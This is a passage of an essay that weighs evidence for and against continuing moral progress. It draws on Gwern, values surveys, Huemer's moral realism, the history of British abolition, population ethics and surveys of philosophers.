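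One reply is that many of these changes are in people's beliefs about facts rather than in their values. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought it no moral advance to stop executing witches because we no longer believe they exist, just as a man isn't humane for setting no mousetraps if he believes his house has no mice. By the same reasoning, an atheist who ignores the god Pan hasn't excluded anyone from moral concern, since he doesn't believe Pan exists.

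This reply removes the gods from the list of losses, but it should also remove some of the gains. If Europeans came to oppose slavery partly because they stopped believing that Africans were naturally suited to it, or came to oppose cruelty to dogs because they learned that dogs feel pain, those changes were also partly factual. One can count all such changes or none, but if none count, the record of purely moral change has fewer gains as well as fewer losses.

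The dead are harder to dismiss as a case of lost moral standing. Some ancestor worship rested on a belief that the dead could eat or take revenge, but a person can care about what happens to her children or her life's work after her death without expecting to know about it. On views that give weight to such wishes, ignoring them excludes the dead from moral concern. The dead seem to count for less than they once did, and few lists of moral progress mention this. Limits on wills don't prove that the dead now count for nothing, since these limits also protect living people from rules that nobody can change.

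Whether a history shows steady progress also depends on when it starts. According to Gwern, northern European peoples used little judicial torture before Roman rule, a great deal under it, and little again afterwards. Torture returned when centralising states revived Roman law, and those states later abolished it. China went through more such cycles. A history that begins in 1700 starts near a peak and shows only the decline.

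Milder conduct may also reflect safer conditions. The United States has executed nobody for treason in decades, but Gwern doubts that Americans have become more merciful to traitors. Traitors pose little threat to a country with oceans on two sides, friendly neighbours and a huge military. The Rosenbergs, whom the United States executed for nuclear espionage in 1953, had helped with the one weapon that threatened its existence. Severe punishment might return if the danger did. Anyone who expects moral progress to continue has to assume either that the safety will last or that the new attitudes would survive without it.

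Gwern also finds it odd that anyone could predict moral progress. If we know which of our views our descendants will reject, why don't we reject them now? Perhaps some people do, but self-interest and habit hold back the rest. Thomas Jefferson expected slavery to end but kept his slaves. In that case, the obstacle is motivation, and more knowledge alone would not remove it.

### Farms, prisons and lost rights

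Some groups have fared worse recently even though beliefs about whether they exist have not changed. The largest is farmed animals. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, the number of chickens slaughtered each year rose from under 7 billion in 1961 to about 75 billion in 2022. Population growth explains only part of this, since the number slaughtered per person rose from about two to more than nine. Most of these chickens lived in crowded sheds, and breeders had selected them to grow so fast that many had trouble walking. Official statistics record fish by weight, so nobody knows exactly how many fish are killed.

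It isn't clear that the moral circle shrank. *The Moral Circle is not a Circle*, another forum essay, argues that factory farming probably did not cause a contraction in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside it. People in 1900 might have built such farms if they had known how. On this account, attitudes stayed much the same, or even improved, while technology made indifference far more harmful. This still weakens the argument from moral progress, because it shows that conditions can get much worse for a group while laws and attitudes concerning it improve, if people's power over it grows faster than their concern.

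The treatment of prisoners is also hard to call progress. American state and federal prisons held about 200,000 people in the early 1970s and about 1.6 million in 2009. The number has since fallen to roughly 1.25 million. Gwern quotes an estimate that at least 50,000 men in American prisons are in solitary confinement, which early Quaker reformers tried and gave up because of its effects on prisoners' minds. The US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in detention in 2008, though the authorities had confirmed fewer than a thousand incidents. Public flogging was cruel, but people could at least see how severe it was. Imprisonment has not grown everywhere, and Russia's prison population has more than halved since 2000.

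Political rights have also receded in many places. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, reported in 2025 that freedom had declined for the nineteenth year in a row, with 60 countries getting worse in 2024 and 34 improving. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated in its 2025 report that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracies. In Afghanistan, the Taliban have barred girls from secondary school since 2021.

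*The global development of value orientations, political support and democracy*, a political science article, disputes the scale of the decline. It argues that the losses since the mid-2000s occurred mainly in a few populous countries, such as India, Russia and Turkey. If every country counts equally, gains elsewhere offset these losses, and the average quality of democracy has been stable since the early 1990s.

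Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Counting people shows how many have rights, and by that measure the decline is serious. To find out whether some force pushes societies in one direction, it makes more sense to treat each society as a separate case. The results then look better, but three decades of stability are not much evidence of such a force either.

### What surveys of values have found

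Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked representative samples in many countries the same questions in successive waves. *Emancipating Sexuality* uses the first five waves, which ended in 2008, to measure acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce on a scale from 0 to 1. Acceptance rose by an average of 0.10 across fifty societies over about 17 years, rising by more than 0.05 in 37 of them and falling by more than 0.05 in five. In eleven rich, post-industrial societies, acceptance rose by 0.20 between 1981 and 2008, and support for gender equality rose by 0.10.

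Acceptance of sexual freedom is one part of what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual choice, equality of opportunity and a say for everyone. His *Why the Future Is Democratic* (2021) describes these values as spreading slowly but steadily around the world. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* (2026) cites research that found a related shift, toward valuing independence and self-expression, in 39 of 53 countries between 1960 and 2011.

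Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries' average answers to 27 of 40 survey questions grew further apart between 1981 and 2022. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries and measured the spread of the national averages by their standard deviation. The spread grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience.

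Australia and Pakistan illustrate the pattern. Between the first and most recent surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

More countries joined the survey over time, which could by itself have made the sample more varied. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had taken part in each of three decades. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the distance did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. Neighbouring countries grew more alike. Disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others, with no general trend. The study covers only 40 questions, and its samples may miss groups such as indigenous peoples.

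Societies can all become more accepting while the differences between them grow. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. The article on value orientations and democracy found the same pattern across 89 countries, with emancipative values rising globally but much faster in established democracies.

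Convergence depends on whether the others will catch up. Suppose two countries follow the same S-shaped path from rejecting a practice to accepting it, one twenty years behind the other. When 27 per cent of people in the leading country accept it, 5 per cent do in the other, a gap of 22 points. Twenty years later the figures are 73 and 27 per cent, a gap of 46. After another twenty years they are 95 and 73 per cent, and the gap is 22 again. Researchers who surveyed only the first twenty years would report divergence, even though both countries were moving towards the same level of acceptance.

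The slowdown in divergence after the 2000s fits this story, but other evidence doesn't. Pakistan moved away from Australia on obedience, so it was not just following the same path later. On the questions where countries diverged most, average answers in Asia and Africa hardly changed, even though many Asian countries became far richer. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) found that emancipative values had increasingly become a mark of Western rather than Eastern identity in Europe. If people reject a value because their rivals hold it, then as more of those rivals adopt it, it may spread more slowly elsewhere.

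Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, accepts the finding that societies' values have diverged and suggests that they may continue to do so. He puts the average increase in spread across the 40 questions at 28 per cent. He compares modernisation to water on a seed. He argues that wealth gives people more freedom to act on the values they already have, so societies that start with different values grow further apart.

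As a further test, Talhelm compared Chinese provinces that historically grew rice with those that grew wheat. Rice farming required villages to share irrigation and labour, and he links it to a more collectivist culture today. Between 1982 and 2020, income per person in China rose from about $100 to about $10,000, while the correlation between rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations living together, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. But China has only about thirty provinces, so a change of that size could easily be due to chance. The stronger result is that the correlation persisted, whereas one would expect it to disappear if wealth made all cultures alike.

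These surveys also measure only a small part of moral standing. Their questions cover divorce, obedience and trust in institutions, and almost none concern whether chickens, foreigners or future generations matter. They record what people tell an interviewer, which may differ from how people behave. Talhelm notes that modernisation lowers birth rates almost everywhere, so behaviour has converged in this respect even though many stated values have diverged.

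### How the verdict depends on the moral view

Two people could agree on every date and number above and still disagree about whether the changes were improvements. For example, acceptance of abortion counts as a gain in the index used in *Emancipating Sexuality*, but someone who thinks fetuses have full moral standing would count it as a loss. Gwern observes that if that view is right, the millions of abortions each year would cancel out centuries of moral progress.

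A less familiar moral disagreement concerns smaller families. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have a little over two now. Most people regard this decline as a good or neutral result of women having more choice. But under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, the happy lives that never began also count as a loss.

Suppose 100 couples could have four children each, with lives worth 60 units of wellbeing, or two children each, with lives worth 80. The children's total wellbeing would be 400 × 60 = 24,000 units in the larger families and 200 × 80 = 16,000 in the smaller ones. The average child is better off in the smaller families, but the total is a third lower. To make up the difference, the 200 parents would each have to gain 40 units from having fewer children, which is half the wellbeing in one of the 80-unit lives.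 A total utilitarian could therefore see the fall in family size as one of the largest losses in history, unless it led to larger gains later. Someone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody would see no loss, because children who were never born can't be worse off.

Total utilitarians might also disagree with one another about whether an additional person adds to total welfare, because most of them count animals' welfare too. If the typical chicken lives six weeks, the 75 billion slaughtered in 2022 together lived about 8.7 billion years, or just over one year for each person alive. An additional person still adds to the total if a year in a crowded shed is a tenth as bad as an ordinary human year is good, but if it is equally bad, the suffering of the chickens that person eats cancels the gain.

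## Why moral views changed, and whether the causes will last

A trend supports a forecast only if its cause will last. Dutch men became about 20 centimetres taller between the mid-nineteenth century and the end of the twentieth, mainly because of better food and less disease. Nobody expects them to grow another 20 centimetres, because most Dutch children now have enough to eat. Likewise, whether moral beliefs will keep becoming more inclusive depends on what has made them more inclusive so far. There are five common explanations.

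| Explanation | Prediction for the past | Prediction for the future |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning leads people toward moral truth | Separate societies reach similar views, and argument comes before change | Beliefs keep improving while people can reason freely |
| Security and wealth make people more inclusive | Safe, rich societies change first, and threats undo the change | Inclusion lasts as long as security does |
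| Excluded groups force the change | Groups gain standing when they gain the power to disrupt | Groups that can organise will gain, and others may not |
| People conform to powerful societies | Views spread through trade, diplomacy and conquest | Views follow whoever is strongest |
| Chance | Small accidents decide which views win | No particular direction |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, chance might determine where a new moral view first gains support, and the power of the country that adopts it might determine how far it spreads.

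### Reason and moral truth

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer compared reasoning to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. Someone who has to justify her conduct to her group can't just say that it benefits her, because that gives nobody else a reason to accept it. She has to appeal to a standard that counts her interests no more than anyone else's. But then she will find it hard to explain why outsiders' interests count for less, because which group someone belongs to seems as arbitrary as which person she is. Reasoning that began as a way to settle disputes within a group can therefore lead toward equal concern for everyone.

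People can get off this escalator, however. If everyone in a discussion belongs to the same group, they have little motive to bring up outsiders' interests. An assembly of slaveholders could reason impartially about one another's claims for centuries without considering the claims of the people they enslave.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that history shows moral reasoning tracks the truth. He thinks moral realism best explains the rise of liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He cites the end of slavery, the spread of voting rights and a fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. These changes have continued for centuries and reached nearly every country.

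Huemer considers and rejects other causes. Genes can't have changed fast enough, since American segregation laws ended only in the 1960s. The Civil War explains why the United States freed its slaves, but not why every other country abolished slavery too. Slavery may have suited farming economies better than industrial ones, but that would not explain why people in the same period also gave women the vote, stopped torturing suspects and came to see war as less glorious. If each change had a separate cause, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they all fit the idea of equal respect for persons.

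Huemer's own explanation is that culture, emotion and self-interest distort everyone's moral judgement, but some people's a little less. Those people need not be moral geniuses. They notice some of their society's errors, though they seldom get far ahead of it. John Locke, for example, argued in the 1680s that states should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists because he thought their oaths were worthless. Once religious toleration was normal, later reformers could extend it to atheists. Huemer expects reformers to prevail in the long run because they tend to reason better than their opponents and to have more influence, as writers, professors or political leaders.

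Huemer says that slavery ended because it was unjust. He means that its injustice made abolition predictable, if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and people tend to abolish what they believe is seriously unjust. He doesn't mean that injustice acts on people like a physical force.

But the same process could work if reformers were only early to adopt views that later became fashionable. If educated city-dwellers prefer individual freedom because of the way they live, they will still write most of the books, persuade others one step at a time and probably win. Influential reformers have also pushed in illiberal directions. In the early twentieth century, eminent scientists and university presidents supported eugenics, and more than thirty American states passed laws allowing doctors to sterilise people without their consent. Doctors sterilised some 60,000 people under these laws.

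The changes may also fit together because one campaign led to another. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that the nineteenth-century movement for women's rights came directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that people turned against flogging in the Royal Navy partly because they had turned against it on plantations. A realist can reply that campaigners reused an argument because it was a good one. That may be true, but people who only disliked being inconsistent would have reused it too.

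Huemer's strongest evidence is that different societies reached the same moral views, so it matters how independently they reached them. If ten isolated societies each settled a moral question by tossing a coin, the chance of all ten reaching the same answer would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. If one society tossed the coin and the other nine copied its answer, all ten would agree. A participant in the forum thread *I'm interviewing historian of abolitionism Christopher Brown* asks how many independent or semi-independent abolitionist movements there were, as opposed to one big movement that began with the Quakers and Britain and was spread around the world mainly by Europeans.

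Most of the evidence points to one main movement against slavery. Muslim revivals in West Africa, for example, tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders, but Brown says they did not oppose slavery as such. Agreement among countries that copied or obeyed one another is much weaker evidence of moral truth than agreement among the same number of countries that reached their views independently.

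Other philosophers accept much of Huemer's history but reject his explanation. Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that anti-realism fits the historical data better. *Moral Teleology* attributes modern improvements to cultural evolution and argues that realism can't account for them.

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral argument had tended to produce agreement, so fully rational people would probably resolve disputes that now seem intractable. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls the claim about the past the Historical Thesis. The support it gives Smith's prediction depends on how much past agreement came from argument, and much of it came from conquest, trade and imitation.

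### Security and wealth

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain why people came to care about outsiders. On the standard evolutionary account, humans evolved to cooperate within their own groups and compete with others. According to Fabiano's *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress* (2020), Buchanan and Powell answer that human morality is flexible. Where there is little violence, scarcity, disease or conflict between groups, cooperating with outsiders is advantageous, and people can extend their concern to them.

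Inclusion should therefore shrink when people feel threatened. In 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA tortured prisoners. The public later turned against internment, and Congress apologised for it in 1988, so a reversal need not last once the danger has passed. But people only have to believe they are in danger for inclusion to shrink, and a ruler who benefits from their hostility to outsiders has a reason to keep them afraid.

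Fabiano doubts that flexibility is enough. Abolishing slavery, one of Buchanan and Powell's own examples of success, took a long campaign that met extreme resistance, including a civil war. A world with nuclear weapons may not have time for moral change that slow, or survive a conflict on that scale.

Welzel and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart connect values with economic development. As countries industrialise, people tend to become more secular, and as countries move on to a knowledge economy, people care less about survival and more about self-expression. Inglehart thought this happened because people who grow up taking survival for granted give more weight to freedom and tolerance.

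Huemer objects that aristocrats were rich and secure for centuries without becoming liberal. But wealth may affect whole societies differently from individuals. *Testing Moral Progress*, an Overcoming Bias blog post, notes that richer societies spend a larger fraction of their income on medicine, while richer people within a society spend a smaller fraction. Women in rich societies also have far fewer children than women in poor ones, even where rich and poor people within the same society have about the same number. So the values of aristocrats in poor societies may be weak evidence of how values change when nearly everyone is well fed. The post concludes that rising wealth explains changes in values much better than a slow discovery of moral truth.

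If so, further economic growth might spread liberal values to poor countries, but its effect in countries that are already rich is less clear. Forethought adds that liberal values may have spread because societies that held them did better economically. That advantage might disappear if advanced AI left human labour with no economic value.

### Protest and pressure to conform

Excluded groups have often had to force concessions from people who benefited from excluding them. In 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, then the richest slave colony in the Americas, began the revolution that led to Haiti's independence. Colonial subjects, women and industrial workers later won rights through protests, strikes and sometimes war.

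Huemer thinks the conscience of the powerful mattered more. He says that Genghis Khan would probably have executed a Gandhi at once, and that Britain gave up its empire out of scruple, not weakness. But Britain in 1947 was deep in debt and short of troops, while France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria before it left. Protest probably works best against rulers who have some scruples and for whom repression is expensive.

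Governments also adopt moral standards to please other governments. Ethiopia promised to suppress slavery when it joined the League of Nations in 1923. Most dictatorships now claim to be democracies, which Forethought notes would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. Globalisation strengthens this pressure because countries with similar standards find it easier to trade and avoid war.

This kind of pressure would have spread other values just as well. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. In that case, the recent trend would be a single large shift that happened to be liberal, and another great power could start a different one.

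### How Britain abolished slavery

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was contingent, meaning that history could have gone differently. Schliesser (2023) notes in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* that MacAskill's main example of a successful moral entrepreneur is the Quaker Benjamin Lay, who spent decades denouncing slaveholders in his own church. MacAskill draws heavily on the research of Brown, who argues in *Moral Capital* that an antislavery movement appeared at the time of the American Revolution partly because abolition allowed Britons to restore their moral standing.

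The moral arguments against slavery were much older than the movement against it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Brown says that late Roman and medieval legal thinkers already regarded slavery as contrary to nature, and that the idea of natural rights had existed for centuries without leading anyone to organise against slavery. He infers that the idea would not necessarily have produced a movement later either.

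The Quakers were the first community to reject slavery consistently. Some objected from the 1680s, and because Quakers had no priesthood, nobody had the authority to silence them. By the 1770s the Quakers had decided that slaveholders could not remain members.

Where Quakers lived also mattered. In Pennsylvania and neighbouring colonies, enslaved people usually made up 5 or 10 per cent of the population and did much the same work as poor white people, so Quakers could question slavery without threatening the whole economy. Some Quakers criticised slavery in Barbados, which depended on slave-grown sugar, but they soon had to stop, and no lasting opposition developed there.

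The American Revolution brought slavery to the attention of a much larger public. British writers mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. According to Brown, neither side intended to free anyone. But once people on both sides of the Atlantic were blaming each other for slavery, it no longer seemed impossible to change, and opposing it became a sign of virtue. Most British people who signed petitions against slavery gave up little by doing so, because few of them profited from it.

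In 1787 Thomas Clarkson and a small group of mostly Quakers founded a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, but Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. The government that secured the ban took office after the prime minister, William Pitt, died. It lasted only about a year, and abolition was one of the few things its leading members agreed on.

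Slavery continued in the colonies for another generation. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica in the winter of 1831. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more people the vote and weakened the slaveholders' allies in Parliament. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Some historians have looked for an economic cause of abolition. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery helped finance Britain's industrial growth, and that industrialists then turned against a declining plantation economy they no longer needed. But Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) found that the British slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Brown says that most specialists now reject the claim that falling profits led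 to abolition, and he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

Brown also rejects the idea that growing wealth and education turned people against slavery, since the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to it. The Netherlands was rich, Protestant and commercial, like Britain, yet it never had a mass antislavery movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. Brown's objection is weaker against Inglehart's version of the idea, which is about whole populations that take survival for granted. Most Britons in 1787 didn't have that security, so Inglehart's theory can't explain British abolition.

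The strongest argument that economic change influenced abolition may be that it changed who took part in politics. Brown allows that economic growth and wider voting rights brought into politics people who had enough money to take part but not enough to own slaves, and who resented slave owners' privileges. He thinks historians should re-examine the link between abolition and the Industrial Revolution.

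Brown's claim about contingency applies mainly to the start of the abolitionist movement, which he thinks was very unlikely to happen. Once the movement existed, campaigners could keep trying until the political situation favoured them, so some law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely.

Even if abolition was unlikely in eighteenth-century Britain, it might have been likely to happen somewhere eventually. Suppose a successful movement has to overcome four obstacles, with an even chance of overcoming each. A single attempt then has a 1 in 16 chance, but the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72 per cent. If each attempt has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of at least one success in twenty is about 2 per cent. Thousands of years of slavery without an organised movement to abolish it suggest that the chance was usually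 very small. But newspapers, mass petitions and elected parliaments may have raised it permanently, and all were spreading whether or not Clarkson took up the cause.

### Judging the past by values it produced

We judge past moral changes by values that those changes helped to produce, so morality's growing resemblance to our own, which Yudkowsky described, can easily look like progress. Suppose a society has answers to ten yes-or-no moral questions, and every century it picks one question at random and answers it again by tossing a coin. A citizen who accepts all ten present answers would agree, on average, with about 8 of the answers from five centuries ago, 6.7 from ten centuries ago and 5.6 from twenty centuries ago. She would see two thousand years of steady improvement, even though the answers had changed only by chance.

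Huemer replies that learning a belief from one's culture doesn't make it unreliable. Most people believe the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because experts say so, and in most past societies trusting the experts would have led to a false answer. We still know the Earth's age, because scientists determined it by a reliable method. If a reliable process also produced our belief that slavery is wrong, we can know that too.

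People can check a scientific method by its results. Someone who distrusts astronomers can still see whether an eclipse happens on the day they predicted. A moral realist needs a comparable test to show that moral beliefs have improved, and have not just come to resemble our own. Plausible candidates are consistency, better factual beliefs and the approval of those affected.

Consistency favours abolition in a society that already believes in natural rights, and Quaker writers used this argument effectively against the American rebels. But people can also become more consistent by giving up the better of two conflicting beliefs. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said the American founders had been wrong to assume the races were equal. His position was more consistent than that of Jefferson, who owned slaves but wrote that all men are created equal.

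Better factual beliefs are more convincing evidence, because defenders of slavery often relied on false claims. Aristotle, for example, thought that some people lacked the capacity to govern themselves and were slaves by nature. Still, information alone often changes little. Brown describes West African princes who had traded slaves before they were captured and taken across the Atlantic as slaves themselves. After the British sent them home, they went back to trading slaves, although they knew what slavery was like.

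Approval by those affected is probably the best of these tests. Enslaved people ran away, rebelled and bought their freedom long before anyone held modern liberal values, so their opposition to slavery did not come from those values. Few freed people wanted to be slaves again. However, slaveholders often disapproved of abolition, so the test works only if their wishes don't automatically outweigh those of the people they owned. Someone who denies that people are moral equals could reject even that condition.

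The abolition of slavery does well on all three tests, which gives us a reason to call it an improvement beyond the fact that it resembles what we now believe. Other changes are harder to assess. We can't ask the dead whether they object to our no longer tending their graves, and people who disagree about abortion disagree about whether a fetus's interests count.

### Beings who cannot speak for themselves

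If excluded groups won most of the past gains for themselves, those gains give little reason to expect better treatment of animals, which can't organise politically. But some groups have gained protection without organising. Young children, for example, did not lead the campaigns against child labour. In 1874 Henry Bergh, founder of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, helped rescue Mary Ellen Wilson, a girl in New York who had been beaten, and the case led to the founding of a society to protect children.

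Sympathetic outsiders can therefore achieve something, but more easily when they ask little of everyone else. British petitioners could oppose slavery without changing how they lived, whereas most people in rich countries eat meat. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he eats a lot of meat, though he thinks doing so is ethically indefensible. He can imagine people condemning it in 20, 50 or 200 years, when they have better alternatives. Cheap substitutes could make meat-eating easier to question, just as slavery was easier to question where less depended on it. Growing wealth has so far had the opposite effect, since people generally eat more meat as they become richer.

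Digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences or interests of their own, could be in a worse position than animals. Nobody knows whether such minds will exist. If they do, people could design them to accept servitude and even enjoy it, as Forethought warns. An animal that struggles or cries out gives some evidence of what it wants, but a digital mind's contentment might show only that its designers had made it content, not that people had treated it well. And if much of the economy depended on such minds, anyone who objected to owning them would be in a position more like that of the Quakers in Barbados, where the economy depended on slavery, than that of the Quakers in Pennsylvania.

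## How much disagreement facts and reflection remove

Some moral disputes, such as those over euthanasia, may arise because people expect different consequences. Others rest on what Forethought calls "transparent" errors in reasoning, which people admit once someone points them out. If most moral disagreement has these two causes, better information and clearer thinking should bring people's moral views closer together.

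Michael Dickens predicts on Philosophical Multicore that facts will remove almost all moral disagreement. His prediction depends on answers to some of the hardest questions in philosophy, including what makes someone the same person over time. On person-affecting views, making someone happier is an improvement but creating a happy person is not. Dickens argues that if personal identity has no metaphysical significance, changing the course of a life also creates new "person-moments". Improving a life would then be no different in any relevant way from creating one, and person-affecting views would be false.

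This argument also depends on the moral premise that only a deep metaphysical difference could matter morally. A mother may accept that her son's identity consists only of a continuous body, memory and character, and still care about him in a way she doesn't care about children she might have had. Dickens allows that there may be a way to save person-affecting views, but he thinks that whether there is one is itself a factual question.

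He also suspects that people give priority to preventing suffering because the worst human suffering is far more intense than the greatest happiness. Suppose researchers could measure both and found the suffering 100 times as intense. Someone who refused to accept an hour of the worst pain in return for fifty hours of the greatest pleasure might still give equal weight to pain and pleasure of the same intensity. If she also refused a million hours of pleasure, she would be giving pain more weight, and the measurement would give her no reason to change her mind. Researchers would also need a common unit for pain and pleasure. A brain scan might rank pains against other pains, but something else has to determine how much pleasure equals a given pain. If people's own choices determine that, those who choose differently will get different answers.

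Dickens thinks a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 could take us part of the way to a complete ethical theory. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society's do too. Suppose also that society prefers any outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

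W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem requires positive weights but allows them to be unequal. A slaveholder who gave each free person a weight of 1 and each enslaved person a weight of 0.001 would satisfy every condition.

One of the claims Dickens thinks facts can't settle is that all beings deserve equal concern. In his view, this implies that slavery is wrong, that species makes no moral difference, and that a larger happy population is better. He also sees no way for facts to show that other people's experiences matter at all. So even if facts removed most moral disagreements, those that remained could be among the most important. He says Peter Singer's arguments persuaded him and many others to give equal consideration to everyone's interests, but that we have no theory of what makes an argument for such a claim good.

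### Three disputes taken apart

Most real disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value.

| Dispute | Questions of fact | Questions of value |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | Do relatives put pressure on ill people to ask for it? Can palliative care control their pain? | May a person choose when to die? Is it wrong to kill someone who wants to die? |
| Eating animals | Which animals feel pain, and how much? Do farmers raise fewer chickens when one person stops buying them? | Does an animal's pain count as much as equal human pain? Is painless killing wrong? |
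| Population size | How happy would additional people be? Would they make others richer or poorer? | Does an additional happy life make the world better? How much happiness per person is a larger population worth? |

Experience with legal assisted dying helps answer the factual questions about euthanasia and can also show which moral question matters most. Oregon has let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients since 1997, and patients who ask for them mention losing their autonomy much more often than pain. Someone who supported the law only as a last resort against pain might reconsider, but someone who thinks people may choose when to die would not. A person who believes life is sacred would oppose the law even if its safeguards were perfect.

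Facts may have changed more minds about animals. Some followers of Descartes thought animals were machines without feelings, and hardly anyone now believes this of dogs or pigs. But people who agree that pigs suffer still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat them. Dickens expects that, on reflection, people who support animal welfare but eat factory-farmed meat would resolve the conflict in the animals' favour. He admits they could just as consistently stop caring about animals.

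Population size seems the hardest of the three for facts to settle, as a version of Parfit's mere addition paradox shows. World A contains ten people, each with a wellbeing of 100. World A+ contains the same ten people, still at 100, and ten others at 40, whose lives are worth living. World B contains twenty people at 75. A+ seems no worse than A, because the extra people harm nobody. B seems better than A+, because it is more equal and its average wellbeing is 75 instead of 70. B therefore seems no worse than A. Repeating these steps implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be no worse than A, a conclusion many people cannot accept.

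Dickens blames scope insensitivity, the failure to feel the difference between large numbers, and this may explain why people reject the enormous population. But it doesn't explain why someone would prefer ten people at 100 to twenty at 75, since both populations are small. Missing facts can't explain the disagreement either, because the example states exactly how well off everyone is.

### Do moral philosophers agree?

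Philosophers are trained to find errors in reasoning, and those who work on ethics have more time than most people to correct their own. If such errors caused most moral disagreement, philosophers should at least be moving closer together. A 2020 survey invited 7,685 philosophers, most in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. Respondents could endorse more than one moral theory. Thirty-two per cent accepted or leaned toward deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results. Thirty-one per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do.

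An earlier survey, in 2009, included the same questions. The table gives the percentages of respondents who chose only one view, both at comparable leading departments and among people who answered both surveys.

| View | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
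| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Other answers | 32.3 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |

No moral theory came closer to general acceptance. Among people who answered both times, consequentialism lost its clear lead and the three theories ended up nearly level. Some of the increase in other answers may be due to the 2020 form, which made it easier to endorse several views. Support for realism, the view that there are moral truths, rose slightly without bringing agreement about what those truths are.

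Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. In 2020, 82 per cent thought abortion in the first three months permissible, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. But this agreement may not come from shared reasoning. Two-thirds of the respondents were atheists, and belief in God was strongly correlated with opposing abortion (r = 0.65). A more religious profession might have reflected just as carefully and reached a much smaller majority on abortion. Philosophers were divided on eating animals, with 48 per cent seeing nothing wrong with it in ordinary circumstances and 45 per cent favouring vegetarianism or veganism. Specialists in normative ethics were only slightly more likely to favour vegetarianism or veganism, at 49 per cent.

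Philosophers also disagree about the facts that Dickens hopes will settle moral disputes. On personal identity, 44 per cent favoured a psychological account, 19 per cent a biological one, and 15 per cent the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. Dickens says that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, and counts this as progress, but 22 per cent of those who answered a question about consciousness accepted or leaned toward it. If moral agreement depends on agreement about consciousness, it may take a long time.

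### Whether expertise steadies judgement

Philosophers disagree with one another, and their individual judgments can also depend on the order in which they consider cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, based on the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save them only by pushing someone into its path. People who read Push first were more likely to condemn both acts, while many who read Switch first approved of switching and then condemned pushing. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other participants.

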